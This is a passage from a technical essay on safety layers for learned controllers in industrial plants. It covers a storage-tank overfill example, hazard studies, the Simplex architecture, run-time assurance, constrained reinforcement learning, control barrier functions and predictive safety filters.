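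How often the layer checks matters just as much. At full inflow the level rises 1 cm per second, so a layer that checks once a second should order the valve closed at 2.59 m instead of 2.6 m. Checking every five minutes, as in the Google and Trane deployments, would be useless here because the level can rise 3 m in that time. Even an empty tank could be full to the rim by the next check, and the valve would still need 70 seconds to close.

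### The five premises

The argument for fixed safety layers needs the following to be true:

1. The limits describe every hazard that matters.
2. The layer measures the true state of the plant.
3. The layer can act soon enough and strongly enough.
4. There is a safe state to go to.
5. Whatever misleads or alters the controller cannot also mislead or alter the layer.

If all five hold, the plant stays within its limits whatever the controller does. The proof begins with the plant inside the safe set. At each step, the layer works out where the controller's command could take the plant. It passes the command through if every possible outcome is inside the safe set. Otherwise, it sends a different command that keeps the plant inside. The definition of the safe set guarantees that such a command exists. Either way, the plant is in the safe set at the next step, and the same reasoning applies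 again.

This proof treats the controller only as a source of commands, so the controller could be a neural network or a random number generator. Bertsekas points out that his method yields a collection of control laws, any of which keeps the state in the region, so the layer can let the controller choose among them. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, call this separating capability from authority. The learned controller may be very capable, but it has authority over the equipment only while the safety conditions hold.

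The proof requires knowledge of the plant. For the tank, that means its area, its height, the largest inflow and the timing of the valve, all of which an engineer can measure with a tape and a stopwatch. Measuring these is much easier than predicting what a large neural network will do.

#### Why the conclusion needs each premise

Suppose a supplier pumps the wrong liquid into the tank, and it reacts with the liquid already there. The level never passes 2 m, so a layer that monitors only the level does nothing. The tank heats up while the plant stays within its stated limits. Without the premise that the limits cover the hazards, the conclusion is still true but no longer means that people are safe.

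If the gauge reads half a metre too low, the layer orders closing at an indicated 2.6 m, when the real level is 3.1 m and the tank is already overflowing. The proof still holds if the maximum error is known. For example, if the gauge is never more than 5 cm out, the layer can order closing at 2.55 m. Engineers can do little about an error of unknown size. The layer can also work without a flow meter by assuming the worst case, full inflow at all times, and closing at 2.6 m, but this gives up some storage when the tank is filling slowly.

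The tank example shows that a trip must act quickly, and real trips can be about as slow as the one in that example. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade journal PTQ, works through a trip on a steam line whose cooling water has failed. The temperature sensor takes 5 to 40 seconds to respond, the logic 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, the signal half a second and the valve 9 to 18 seconds. The total is 15 to 60 seconds, and in the slow case most of the delay comes from the sensor.

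Engineers also leave a margin in case equipment becomes slower. A note from Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control (InstMC) quotes a rule of thumb that the response should take less than half the time between the trip point and the harm. The response here, shutting the tank's valve, takes 70 seconds, so the rule would require more than 140 seconds of full inflow between the trip and the overflow, which puts the trip below 1.6 m. That is very cautious, because the rule ignores the drop in inflow as the valve closes. But a trip at 2.6 m leaves no margin. If the valve took 90 seconds to close instead of 60, the level would rise by 0.55 m and the tank would overflow. A sensible trip level lies between 1.6 m and 2.6 m.

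A layer also has to work when the moment comes. While the investigation of the Buncefield explosion was still under way, HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warned that details of how a site installs and tests its high-level safety system are critical to whether it works. (COMAH is the British regime for controlling major accident hazards.)

In the tank's safe state, the inlet is shut and the liquid inside stays where it is, but the liquid that was on its way still has to go somewhere. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* allows other measures at an existing tank if its owner can show that an independent automatic system to prevent overfilling would create more serious risks elsewhere. In some plants, no action is safe for everything connected to the equipment, so the safe set is empty and the layer has nothing to enforce.

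The premise about independence matters because the evidence that the layer always measures the true state and always acts in time comes from tests on ordinary days. If both were guaranteed, it would hardly matter what the layer shares with the controller. But a shared level gauge can pass every test for years and then freeze, which disables control and protection together. If the controller and the layer sit on the same computer, an attacker who can change the controller's program may also be able to change the layer's limits.

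IEC 61511 is the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems. As quoted in HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units*, it bars the safety system from sharing a device with the ordinary control system if a single failure of that device could both create a demand on the safety system and disable its response. The standard allows an exception if an analysis has confirmed that the overall risk is acceptable. Such an analysis is harder to trust for a learned controller, because nobody can say how often the controller will create a demand.

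### Harm that no limit mentions

The premise that the limits describe every hazard that matters is the hardest of the five to check by measurement. Unlike a valve's response time, the number of hazards people have failed to think of can't be measured.

Much of the harm a controller can do is undramatic. It can waste energy, wear out equipment, or make a product that the customer sends back. A tank filled to 2 m satisfies the level limit even if the liquid is off-specification. Similarly, a controller that fully opens and closes the filling valve every two minutes puts the valve through 720 full cycles a day, but the tank's safe set allows this because the level stays well within bounds.

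Engineers can often turn such a harm into a limit once they have thought of it. To enforce a rule like the one on chiller switching in the Trane trials, the layer has to remember recent switching, so the state must include it. Other harms are harder to turn into limits. A laboratory may take hours to establish that a product is off specification, and by then the product is in the tank. Zheng and colleagues note that a monitor cannot check some properties while the system runs, because they depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, or because the check would take too long.

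The safety layer may even cause some of the actuator wear. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, discuss layers that correct commands near the edge of the safe set, where small fluctuations can rapidly switch the correction on and off. This switching wears out the actuators even when the plant stays within its limits.

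#### Combinations of permitted commands

A second gap is that commands can be harmless separately but dangerous together. Suppose each of two tanks has a safety layer that diverts its inflow to the other tank when it gets too full. The fuel storage guidance lists diversion to another tank as one automatic way to prevent an overfill. Each layer works as long as the other tank has room. A controller can fill both tanks to just below their trip levels without breaking either limit, but then neither layer has a safe state left, because the other tank is also nearly full.

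The theory covers this case. If x contains both levels, the safe set excludes the states in which neither tank can take the other's liquid. But someone has to notice that the two tanks belong in one calculation. A supervisory controller that sets many loops at once can produce combinations of conditions that would rarely arise under separate operators, each looking after one unit.

### Limits that are too costly to compute

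Finding every dangerous combination of conditions in a whole plant with a single calculation would take too much computation. The most direct method divides the range of each quantity into cells and checks every combination. With 100 cells per quantity, a tank described by level and inflow has 10,000 combinations, and a system with four quantities has 100 million. The 50 measurements in the Trane trials would produce 10¹⁰⁰. According to *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel*, direct methods had in practice been limited to about four dimensions.

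Using fewer cells is risky. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) explains that the usual grid methods for viability kernels are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of infinitely small cells, and that a finite grid can label unsafe states as safe. The paper offers a method that avoids this error, the most serious one, by erring on the cautious side at any resolution.

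The proof works for any controlled invariant set, even if it isn't the largest safe set, as long as the plant starts inside it. The rule "close at 2.6 m, whatever the inflow" gives up part of the tank's safe set and still prevents every overflow. For linear systems, *Invariant, Viability and Discriminating Kernel Under-Approximation via Zonotope Scaling* (2019) fits simple geometric shapes inside the safe set with much less computation. But a smaller set may leave very few commands available, and an owner who installs a learned controller to save energy gains little if the layer rejects most of its commands. The heavy computation needed to find limits is therefore mainly a threat to performance, unless it leads engineers to treat each vessel separately and ignore what the vessels share.

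### Covering only the severe hazards

A defender of fixed layers can reply that they have to cover only the accidents that injure people or destroy the plant, and that industry has systematic ways of identifying those accidents. On this view, nobody meant the layers to prevent waste or wear, and managers who notice a high energy bill fix the problem the next month.

The best-known method for identifying hazards is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. For each section of the plant's drawings, a team of engineers and operators combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than" with quantities such as flow, pressure and level. For every combination, they ask what could cause it, what would follow and what already protects against it. For the tank, "more level" leads them to consider the overflow, "less level" the downstream pump running dry, and "other than",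 applied to the liquid, the wrong delivery. The team then decides which of these hazards need further protection.

Once a hazard has been found, someone must still judge how much protection it needs. After Buncefield, investigators recommended that industry agree on common methods for this assessment, according to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*.

The reply is stronger than it may seem, because a HAZOP starts from what happens to the plant and only then looks for causes. A learned controller may find a way of overfilling a tank that no operator ever tried, but the HAZOP already listed "more level" as a deviation, and a trip at the right level stops the overflow whatever caused it. For hazards that show up in one or two physical quantities, such as overfilling or overpressure, the premise is about as well supported with a learned controller as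 without one.

The argument is weaker for combinations of deviations. HAZOP teams usually take deviations one at a time and leave out cases that need two unrelated failures at once, because these are rare. That convention is sensible for two valves that fail independently. But when one program commands both valves, a single cause can produce two bad commands at the same moment, and the combination is no longer rare. An optimiser may even select the combination if it saves energy.

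Plant owners could adapt the study by treating all the controller's outputs as one source of deviations. If each of the 12 settings in the Trane trials can be at its highest or lowest value, there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, which is too many to review in a meeting but few enough to run in a simulator. Different orders and timings add more cases, so testing these combinations would reduce the gap but not close it.

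Minor harms can also become severe over time. Cycling the filling valve 720 times a day only adds to maintenance costs until the valve sticks open. If the safety layer relies on the same valve, it then cannot stop the flow when the level reaches 2.6 m. A hazard study for a learned controller therefore has to identify which minor harms wear down the protective equipment, and either set limits on them or specify a valve for the layer that the controller cannot move.

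## Switching to a simple controller: the Simplex architecture

In the Trane trials, the conventional rules took over after a measurement crossed its limit. The Simplex architecture also pairs a sophisticated controller with a simple one, but its monitor switches to the simple one before the plant leaves the safe set, while that controller can still keep it inside.

### From factory upgrades to flight control

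Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s because manufacturers were afraid to change their software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that improved a product's yield and quality with new setpoints and a slightly different processing sequence. The plant never adopted the change because the technician who wrote the PLC programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had brought the whole process down.

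The usual defence against computer faults was to run the same program on three computers and follow the majority, which doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it, even if the new program is better. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues let the new program run the equipment and kept a trusted one ready to take over. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller balances it, and invited the audience to insert any bugs into the new program as it ran. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

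Sha made the general case in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A set of slides by Foo, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarises it. The argument starts from a model in which a program's chance of running for a time t without failure is

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is the program's complexity, E the effort spent on it and k a constant. Suppose one team could write a program with a 90 per cent chance of getting through a year. If three teams share the same effort, each of their programs has a chance of 0.9³, or 73 per cent, and a majority of the three works with a probability of only 82 per cent. Splitting the effort pays only if the single program would already have reached about 96 per cent, and only if the three programs fail independently, which no known method can assure. Sha concluded that reliability depends on having one simple core that can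 perform the critical functions by itself.

His precedent from aviation was the Boeing 777. Its flight control system has three parallel channels, each with three different processors, to survive hardware faults. It also has a sophisticated new control program and a secondary program based on the 747's. The sophisticated program can fly the aircraft as long as the aircraft stays within the range of states that the secondary program could handle.

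### The monitor and the switching rule

In a plant, the learned controller normally issues the commands. The fallback controller is a well-understood design that gives up performance to recover from as many states as possible. The monitor decides which controller runs the equipment.

Engineers then have to formally verify only the fallback controller and the monitor. Bak (2009), in *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, notes that formally verifying all the control software is often impractical. But the learned controller must not be able to bypass the monitor. In the 1995 design, the controller's program could communicate with the rest of the system only through the safety unit. A program stuck in a loop can also use up the processor time the fallback controller needs, so Sha and colleagues suggested giving the safety unit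 higher priority.

According to *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), the monitor must above all guarantee that the system never enters an unsafe state. A monitor could do this by never letting the learned controller act, so to be useful it must also leave that controller in charge as often as is safe. This requires knowing the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback controller in use can keep the plant within its limits. This region is always part of the safe set, and it is smaller than the safe set if a better controller could rescue the plant from states in which this one would fail.

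### The recoverable region of a linear plant

For a linear plant, engineers can find such a region with a method from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Let x be the plant's deviation from its setpoints. Under the fallback controller it follows

dx/dt = Ax

where the matrix A combines the plant's behaviour with the controller's response. Engineers look for a function that resembles energy,

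V(x) = xᵀPx

with P chosen so that V is positive everywhere except at the setpoint, where it is zero. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x.

If the fallback controller is stable, an engineer can pick any positive definite matrix Q and solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for P. Then dV/dt = −xᵀQx, which is negative everywhere except at the setpoint. V therefore keeps falling, and a plant that starts with V ≤ c never reaches a state with V > c. The states with V ≤ c form an ellipse if x has two components and an ellipsoid if it has more.

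This region must also fit inside the limits. Write each limit as aᵢᵀx ≤ 1. The largest value of aᵢᵀx in the ellipsoid is √(c·aᵢᵀP⁻¹aᵢ), so the largest ellipsoid that respects every limit has

c = the smallest of 1/(aᵢᵀP⁻¹aᵢ).

The list of limits has to include the valve's range. If the fallback controller's command exceeds what a fully open valve can deliver, the plant no longer follows dx/dt = Ax and the proof no longer holds. Different choices of Q give ellipsoids of different shapes, and standard software can search for the one with the largest volume.

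At each check, the monitor computes which states the plant could reach before the next check. If V > c in any of those states, the monitor switches to the simple controller immediately.

The derivation leaves out disturbances. Allowing for them requires V to fall at the edge of the region even under the worst disturbance, which usually means a smaller region. The derivation also shows that the plant will return to its setpoint, but not how long that will take. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing fallback designs for not considering a deadline. V can also be used to set a time limit. If it always falls by at least 1 per cent of its current value per second, it drops to a tenth of its starting value in at most 230 seconds.

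### A monitor for the tank

The storage tank's fallback controller has only one command: close the inlet valve. No other command stops the level rising sooner, so the recoverable region is the whole safe set, h + 5q + 750q² ≤ 3, and the tank needs no ellipsoid. At full inflow, the valve must start to close by the time the level reaches 2.6 m.

A monitor that runs every 10 seconds must switch earlier, at 2.5 m, because at full inflow the level rises 0.1 m between checks. If the monitor measures 2.55 m and does nothing, the level will be 2.65 m at the next check and will reach 3.05 m before the valve has shut.

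| Time between checks (s) | Rise between checks at full inflow (m) | Switching level (m) | Storage given up (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 200 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 600 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1,200 |

The lost 0.1 m holds 200 litres, about 4 per cent of the 5,200 litres below 2.6 m. If the supply failed and the next unit kept drawing 10 litres a second, a tank filled to the switching level would last 500 seconds instead of 520. For most plants that loss is acceptable. An owner who disagrees can run the monitor every second, even if the learned controller still decides only every five minutes.

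More elaborate monitors may need a larger safety margin. Sha and colleagues also built a version with three computers that monitor one another, in which a majority can remove the computer that controls the plant. Removal takes at most twice the longest sampling period. If that period is 10 seconds, the level could rise 0.2 m before removal is complete, so the switching level would be 2.4 m.

### Handing over and handing back

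The command may jump when the system switches controllers. Suppose the learned controller has the filling valve 70 per cent open and the fallback controller, an ordinary level loop, would hold it at 30 per cent. An abrupt change could send a pressure surge through the pipe. For planned upgrades, Sha and colleagues avoid this jump by feeding measurements to the new program and ignoring its output until it has settled. They then connect the new program and disconnect the old one.

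An emergency leaves no time for this, so the fallback controller has to run in the background all along. Until it takes over, its integral term keeps adding up an error that it cannot correct. Engineers can reset the integral at the switch so that the first command equals the valve's current position, and let the controller move smoothly from there. But this gentle start takes time, which they must include when they calculate the recoverable region. The tank's level already rises 0.4 m after the order to close at full inflow, and 0.3 m of that comes from the valve's slow movement.

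If the learned controller caused the emergency, it may cause another as soon as it regains control. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, warn that alternating between two controllers can make the system unstable, even if each is stable by itself. This doesn't necessarily invalidate the safety proof of a correctly built Simplex system, because the monitor always switches while the fallback controller can still recover. However, the plant may never settle, and the repeated switching wears out the valve.

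The simplest remedy is hysteresis, which means switching to the fallback controller and back at different levels. If the fallback controller takes over at 2.5 m and returns control only at 2.0 m, the level must rise half a metre before the next takeover, which takes at least 50 seconds. A wider gap keeps the plant on the less efficient fallback controller for longer.

Another remedy is to blend the two commands,

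u = (1 − σ)·u_learned + σ·u_fallback

and raise σ from 0 to 1 as the plant approaches the edge. This avoids a sudden jump, but Jäger and colleagues point out that the two commands can cancel each other and that the mixture is hard to prove safe. If the learned controller asks for full flow and the fallback controller for none, σ = 0.5 gives half flow, and with the outflow stopped the tank keeps filling.

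### Getting back some of the lost performance

In Sha's paper, as Foo's slides present it, the fallback controller should not restrict the sophisticated one, because the fallback can usually recover from more states. This has proved optimistic for some uses. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, reports that an earlier version of Simplex for self-driving cars can reduce performance substantially even when the learned components have no faults. In that version, the safety layer can intervene only by bringing the car to a full stop.

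Ellipsoids can also exclude much of the permitted region. If each of n quantities has an upper and a lower limit, the largest ellipsoid that fits within the limits fills 79 per cent of the permitted volume for two quantities, 31 per cent for four and 0.25 per cent for ten. The practical loss is smaller than the loss of volume, since a plant spends most of its time near its setpoints. But an optimiser tends to push the plant towards its limits, and an ellipsoid excludes the corners where several limits meet.

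#### Checking a plan at run time

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof of the fallback controller with checks during operation. At each step:

1. The learned controller proposes its next command.
2. The fallback controller proposes a series of commands to follow it.
3. The monitor uses a model of the plant to check that the whole plan stays within the limits and ends in a state where the plant can remain.
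4. If the plan passes, the plant carries out the first command and the monitor stores the rest. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the plant follows the plan stored earlier.

The plant always has a plan that has already passed the check. The fallback controller can itself be a neural network, because a bad plan from it fails the check and is not used.

This recovers much of the tank's lost storage. The switch at 2.5 m assumes full inflow. If the level is 2.7 m and the learned controller commands half flow, the monitor calculates that the level would rise 0.05 m before the next check and 0.125 m while the valve closes. That would bring the level to 2.875 m, so the monitor accepts the command. It would accept half flow up to a level of 2.825 m, but at 2.7 m it would reject full flow, which could raise the level to 3.2 m.

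This freedom depends on the flow staying at the commanded value between checks. A run-time calculation with a model replaces the proof about the fallback controller, but it still gives wrong answers if the model is wrong about the plant. Jäger and colleagues also warn that such checks may miss their deadline on a small onboard computer. This is less of a concern for a tank with 10 seconds between checks than for a robot with a fraction of a second.

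#### Several fallback controllers

Jäger and colleagues still do the proof in advance, but they prepare several fallback controllers. They calculate a recoverable region for each controller under different conditions, and at run time the monitor combines the results that apply. The monitor can then choose the controller that recovers fastest.

For the tank, one fallback controller could close the valve completely and another could throttle it to match the outflow, which keeps liquid moving to the next unit. Throttling is safe only while liquid is leaving the tank, so the monitor would have to confirm the outflow before choosing it, and close the valve if the outflow stopped. Switching between fallback controllers needs its own proof. Engineers can show that the energy-like function falls at every switch, or require each controller to stay active for a minimum time.

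#### Retraining and trying again

In the original design, the learned controller does not learn from being overruled. Neural Simplex adds a rule for returning control to the neural network and retrains the network on the states in which the monitor intervened. A penalty for each intervention could teach the tank's controller to slow the filling before the level reaches 2.5 m. The safety proof still holds after retraining because it does not depend on the network. However, retraining may not reduce the number of interventions, and it may make the network worse at something else.

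Bansal and colleagues describe Neural Simplex as a limited form of communication from the safe controller to the complex one, and extend it in their own design. When the monitor rejects a command, it sends back the constraint the command broke, and the learned controller can propose one more command. If that also fails, the monitor uses its own safe action. With the tank level at 2.7 m, for example, the monitor could reject full flow and send back the limit of 0.014 m³/s. The controller could then continue at that rate and avoid a shutdown. The plant always receives either a command that passed the check or the safe action, so the proof is short.

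In the design by Bansal and colleagues, the safety layer uses the learned program's detection of road lanes, although safety standards normally forbid this. They justify it partly by requiring that lane detection and the obstacle detection it supports do not use each other's output. This requirement is weaker than full independence, because both may use the same sensors.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

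Aviation engineers call this family of designs run-time assurance. The standards organisation ASTM International publishes a standard practice for it, F3269. The first version, from 2017, was for unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 revision covers aircraft systems more broadly. The standard describes how to bound a complex function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The applicant still has to show that the recovery function works on the specific aircraft.

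In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI, Rushby explains why Simplex appeals to certifiers. An adaptive controller, which changes its own behaviour in flight, might save a damaged aircraft. One option is to fly with a classical controller and switch to the adaptive one after damage, but Rushby considers an automatic switch impossible to certify. With Simplex, the adaptive controller can fly all the time inside an envelope that a certified controller protects. The monitor only has to judge whether the aircraft is inside the envelope, which is easier than judging whether it is damaged. But the envelope is calculated for an undamaged aircraft, so the certified controller may be unable to protect it after a wing loses part of its surface.

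Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, find the same pattern in documents from the European and US aviation regulators and in a joint industry standard still in development. In all of them, an independently designed monitor supervises the learned component. Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company that builds systems on this principle, and they acknowledge that the documents range from concept papers to draft standards and do not amount to a single certification regime. Engineers in the field also treat run-time assurance as an addition to confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it. The proof allows any main controller, but every intervention depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller all working.

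### Tests on hardware

Nesti and colleagues tested a Simplex design on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pole upright, and on a small four-wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner. Each machine used a single chip divided into two isolated parts. The neural networks ran under Linux in one part, while the sensing, the monitor, the fallback controller and the motor commands ran in the other. The monitor could therefore step in even when a network's output came late. For the pendulum, the team calculated a recoverable region with Lyapunov's method. The rover's surroundings were too hard to put into equations, so its monitor used limits on speed and on the distance to obstacles. The team reports that, on both machines, the fallback controller prevented faults in the learned component from causing failures.

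Jäger and colleagues tested their choice of fallback controllers on a path-following wheeled robot, first using equations, then in a detailed simulator that included effects the equations omit, and finally on the real robot. They report that the system stayed safe when they injected faults. On the real robot, it also shielded a neural network trained to imitate another driver. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and at most 4.13 milliseconds, which is less than a tenth of the time between commands.

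These results show that a monitor and a fallback controller can work together on real machines with real delays. They are weaker evidence about a chemical plant, which may have hundreds of interacting quantities. The robot's path-following problem has only two, its distance from the path and its heading error, and engineers can write down the robot's equations from its geometry.

According to Foo's slides, chemical processes typically have no precise model, so engineers might have to find the recoverable region by experiment. This is easy for the tank. They can fill it with water to 2 m at full inflow, stop the outflow, signal the valve to close and check whether the level rises by more than 0.4 m. A distillation column is much harder to test, because they would have to push a working column towards its limits, from many directions and with different feeds, to find where the fallback controller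 can no longer bring it back. The fallback controller's past service can't replace these experiments, because a learned controller may leave the plant in a state from which the fallback controller has never had to recover it.

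## Correcting each command with a safety filter

A safety filter is a program that replaces each unsafe command with the nearest command that keeps the plant in the safe set. In the design by Bansal and colleagues, the monitor instead rejects the command and sends back the limit that the command broke, and the learned controller tries again. In the earlier example with the tank at 2.7 m, a safety filter would cut a request for full flow to 0.014 m³/s, whereas a basic Simplex monitor would close the valve.

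Let u_L be the learned controller's command, and keep the earlier notation for the plant. The filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² over u in U, subject to f(x, u, w) in S for every w in W

where the double bars stand for the distance between two commands. If u_L is already safe, the nearest safe command is u_L itself and the filter changes nothing. S can be any controlled invariant set, so at least one command meets the condition as long as the plant is inside it.

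A safety filter reduces the plant's performance less than switching does, but engineers have more to get right. A Simplex monitor has to identify the states from which one fallback controller can recover, and engineers can test that controller beforehand. A filter has to predict how the plant will respond to any command. It may also hold the plant near the edge of the safe set for hours, where small prediction errors matter most.

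### Constrained training

Much of the research on "safe" reinforcement learning puts the limits into the training instead. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the controller with the highest expected score whose expected cost stays within a budget:

E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ ε

Here cₜ is the cost of breaking a limit at step t. The usual method, Lagrangian relaxation, subtracts λ times the cost from the score and raises λ while the controller's cost exceeds the allowed amount.

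The budget applies to an average. If an overflow counts as 1 and the budget is 0.001 per filling, a tank that fills ten times a day may overflow once every hundred days. After training, nothing checks the controller's commands before they reach the valve. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates methods that can enforce a hard limit, such as projection, shielding and safety layers, from methods that only encourage a controller to respect it, such as penalties and Lagrangian relaxation. The review adds that even the first group may fail on a real grid when the model differs from the grid.

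Encouraging a learned controller to respect a safety limit does not ensure that it will. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025), a simulated chemical reactor has to stay below 480 K, because a second, dangerous reaction becomes significant at that temperature. A standard learning algorithm that started from poor initial weights broke the limit in three of ten test episodes.

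Penalties did no better in a simulated data centre. In *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) penalised their controller for straying from a target temperature, which they set as low as 20°C to stay under a limit of 32°C. During 50 days of learning, the controller still exceeded the limit up to about a thousand times, in some cases by more than 15°C.

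### Control barrier functions

The filter's condition, that the next state should lie in S, can be hard to check directly. A control barrier function turns it into a single inequality. It is a function b(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside, and the filter requires

db/dt ≥ −γb

where γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The plant may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Integrating the inequality gives b(t) ≥ b(0)·e^(−γt), which never reaches zero, so a plant that starts inside stays inside. For b to deserve the name, some available command must satisfy the inequality at every state in the set.

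For many plants the rate of change depends linearly on the command, as in dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)u. The filter then solves

minimise ‖u − u_L‖², subject to ∇b·(F + Gu) ≥ −γb and u in U

This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly and reliably. The filter makes the smallest change to the command that keeps b from falling too fast. If the limits in U don't affect the solution, it has an explicit formula. Let s be the amount by which u_L falls short of satisfying the inequality, and let a be the vector ∇b·G. The filter leaves u_L unchanged when s is zero or negative, and otherwise adds s·a/‖a‖² to it.

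#### The tank with a barrier

When the level is 2.8 m, an order to close the valve prevents an overflow only if the inflow is at most 0.0133 m³/s, the solution of 5q + 750q² = 0.2. A filter therefore has to cut the inflow to that value by the time the level reaches 2.8 m, unless the valve is already closing. At the full flow of 0.02 m³/s, the level rises 0.10 m during the ten-second delay. It rises another 0.17 m during the 20 seconds the valve takes to cut the inflow to 0.0133 m³/s, so the filter has to send the order at 2.53 m.

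A barrier function spreads this braking out. Because of the delay, the filter works with the level h and inflow q that the tank will have ten seconds from now, when a command sent now takes effect. It can calculate both from the commands it has already sent, assuming that the outflow has stopped. The barrier is the room left after the valve has closed,

b = 3 − h − 750q²

The command r is the rate at which the valve changes the inflow, and it can be no lower than −1/3000 m³/s per second. Since the level rises at q/2, the barrier changes at −q/2 − 1500q·r, and the condition becomes

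r ≤ γb/(1500q) − 1/3000

When b is large, the right-hand side exceeds anything the valve can do, so every command passes. As b falls, the filter first limits how fast the valve may open, then stops it from opening, then closes it gradually. When b reaches zero, the only permitted command is to close at full speed, which is what the Simplex fallback would do.

The value of γ determines how early this happens. At full flow, throttling has to begin at 2.58 m with γ = 0.5 per second, at 2.4 m with γ = 0.05, and at 1.6 m with γ = 0.01. Throttling earlier makes the last part of filling take longer, but the tank can still eventually fill, which a lower switching level would prevent.

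#### Two tests of barrier filters

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares controllers on the textbook problem of balancing a pole on a cart. A learned controller broke the limits in 23 per cent of time steps without a filter and in none with a barrier filter. Its average score was almost unchanged, at 88.5 without the filter and 88.6 with it. Penalising violations during training only reduced them to 22 per cent of steps, and the score fell to 54. The evidence for the filter is limited, because three training runs of ten final episodes each are too few to exclude, at 95 per cent confidence, a violation in about one episode in ten.

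None of the working plants described earlier reported testing the safety layer against a failing controller. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) reports such a test for a system that helps a pilot steer. In each of four scenarios, the automatic assistance was given a fault. Tracking errors were 8 to 77 per cent larger than the pilot's alone without the filter, but stayed within 14 per cent of the pilot's with it. In the worst case, the assistance reacted 35 times too strongly and made the whole system unstable, yet with the filter on, the error was 13 per cent smaller than with no assistance.

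That is some evidence that a layer can bound any controller. But in the fault scenarios, the filter was active between 67 and 100 per cent of the time. A filter that corrects nearly every command is in effect the controller, so the plant runs only as well as the filter can run it.

### Predictive safety filters

Finding a barrier function for a plant with many interacting quantities can be as hard as finding the safe set. A predictive safety filter needs only a small set C in which the plant can certainly remain, such as "valve shut, level below the rim". At each step it searches for a series of commands u₀, u₁, …, u_N that

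1. keeps every predicted state within the limits,
2. ends in C, and
3. begins with a command u₀ as close as possible to u_L.

The plant carries out the first command, u₀, and the filter keeps the remaining commands as a backup plan. This resembles the Black-Box Simplex architecture, but the Simplex monitor only accepts or rejects the command it receives, while the filter searches for an acceptable first command.

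The safety argument is an induction. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) gives this argument for a robot whose backup plans all end with the robot at rest. Suppose that at some step the filter has a plan that ends in C. At the next step, it looks for a new plan that also ends in C. If it finds one, the robot follows the start of the new plan. If it doesn't, the robot continues with the old plan, which leaves it in C, where it can stay. Either way, the filter again has a valid plan. The induction needs a valid plan at the first step, so operators have to hand over control while the plant is in a condition from which it can recover.

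For the tank, the natural backup plan is to hold the commanded inflow until the next check and then close the valve. With ten seconds between checks, the inflow q at 2.8 m must satisfy 10q + 750q² ≤ 0.2, which limits it to 0.011 m³/s. With one second between checks, the limit is 0.0131 m³/s, close to the ideal 0.0133 m³/s.

*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) measures how much computing time such a check takes. A neural network proposes a series of commands, and a filter either accepts it or continues with the stored plan. The networks alone broke limits in 0.6 to 7.0 per cent of episodes. Adding the filter prevented all violations in tests where the plant behaved as the model predicted. On a simulated robot arm, the network and the filter together took 0.25 to 0.69 milliseconds per decision.

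The same experiments show that a filter can be safe but nearly useless. The first version also required each new plan to improve on the stored one by a set amount, which makes the plant settle at its target. On the arm, only 4.4 per cent of the network's proposals passed, so the plant almost always followed old plans. Counting violations alone would not have revealed this problem. A looser test, under which the plant still provably settles, raised the share of proposals that passed to 97.1 per cent.

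### Shields for decisions with few options

Some decisions, such as whether to turn a pump on or whether to run two chillers or three, have no "nearest" alternative. For these, engineers use a shield, which lists the permitted options in each state. They compute this list the same way they compute the safe set.

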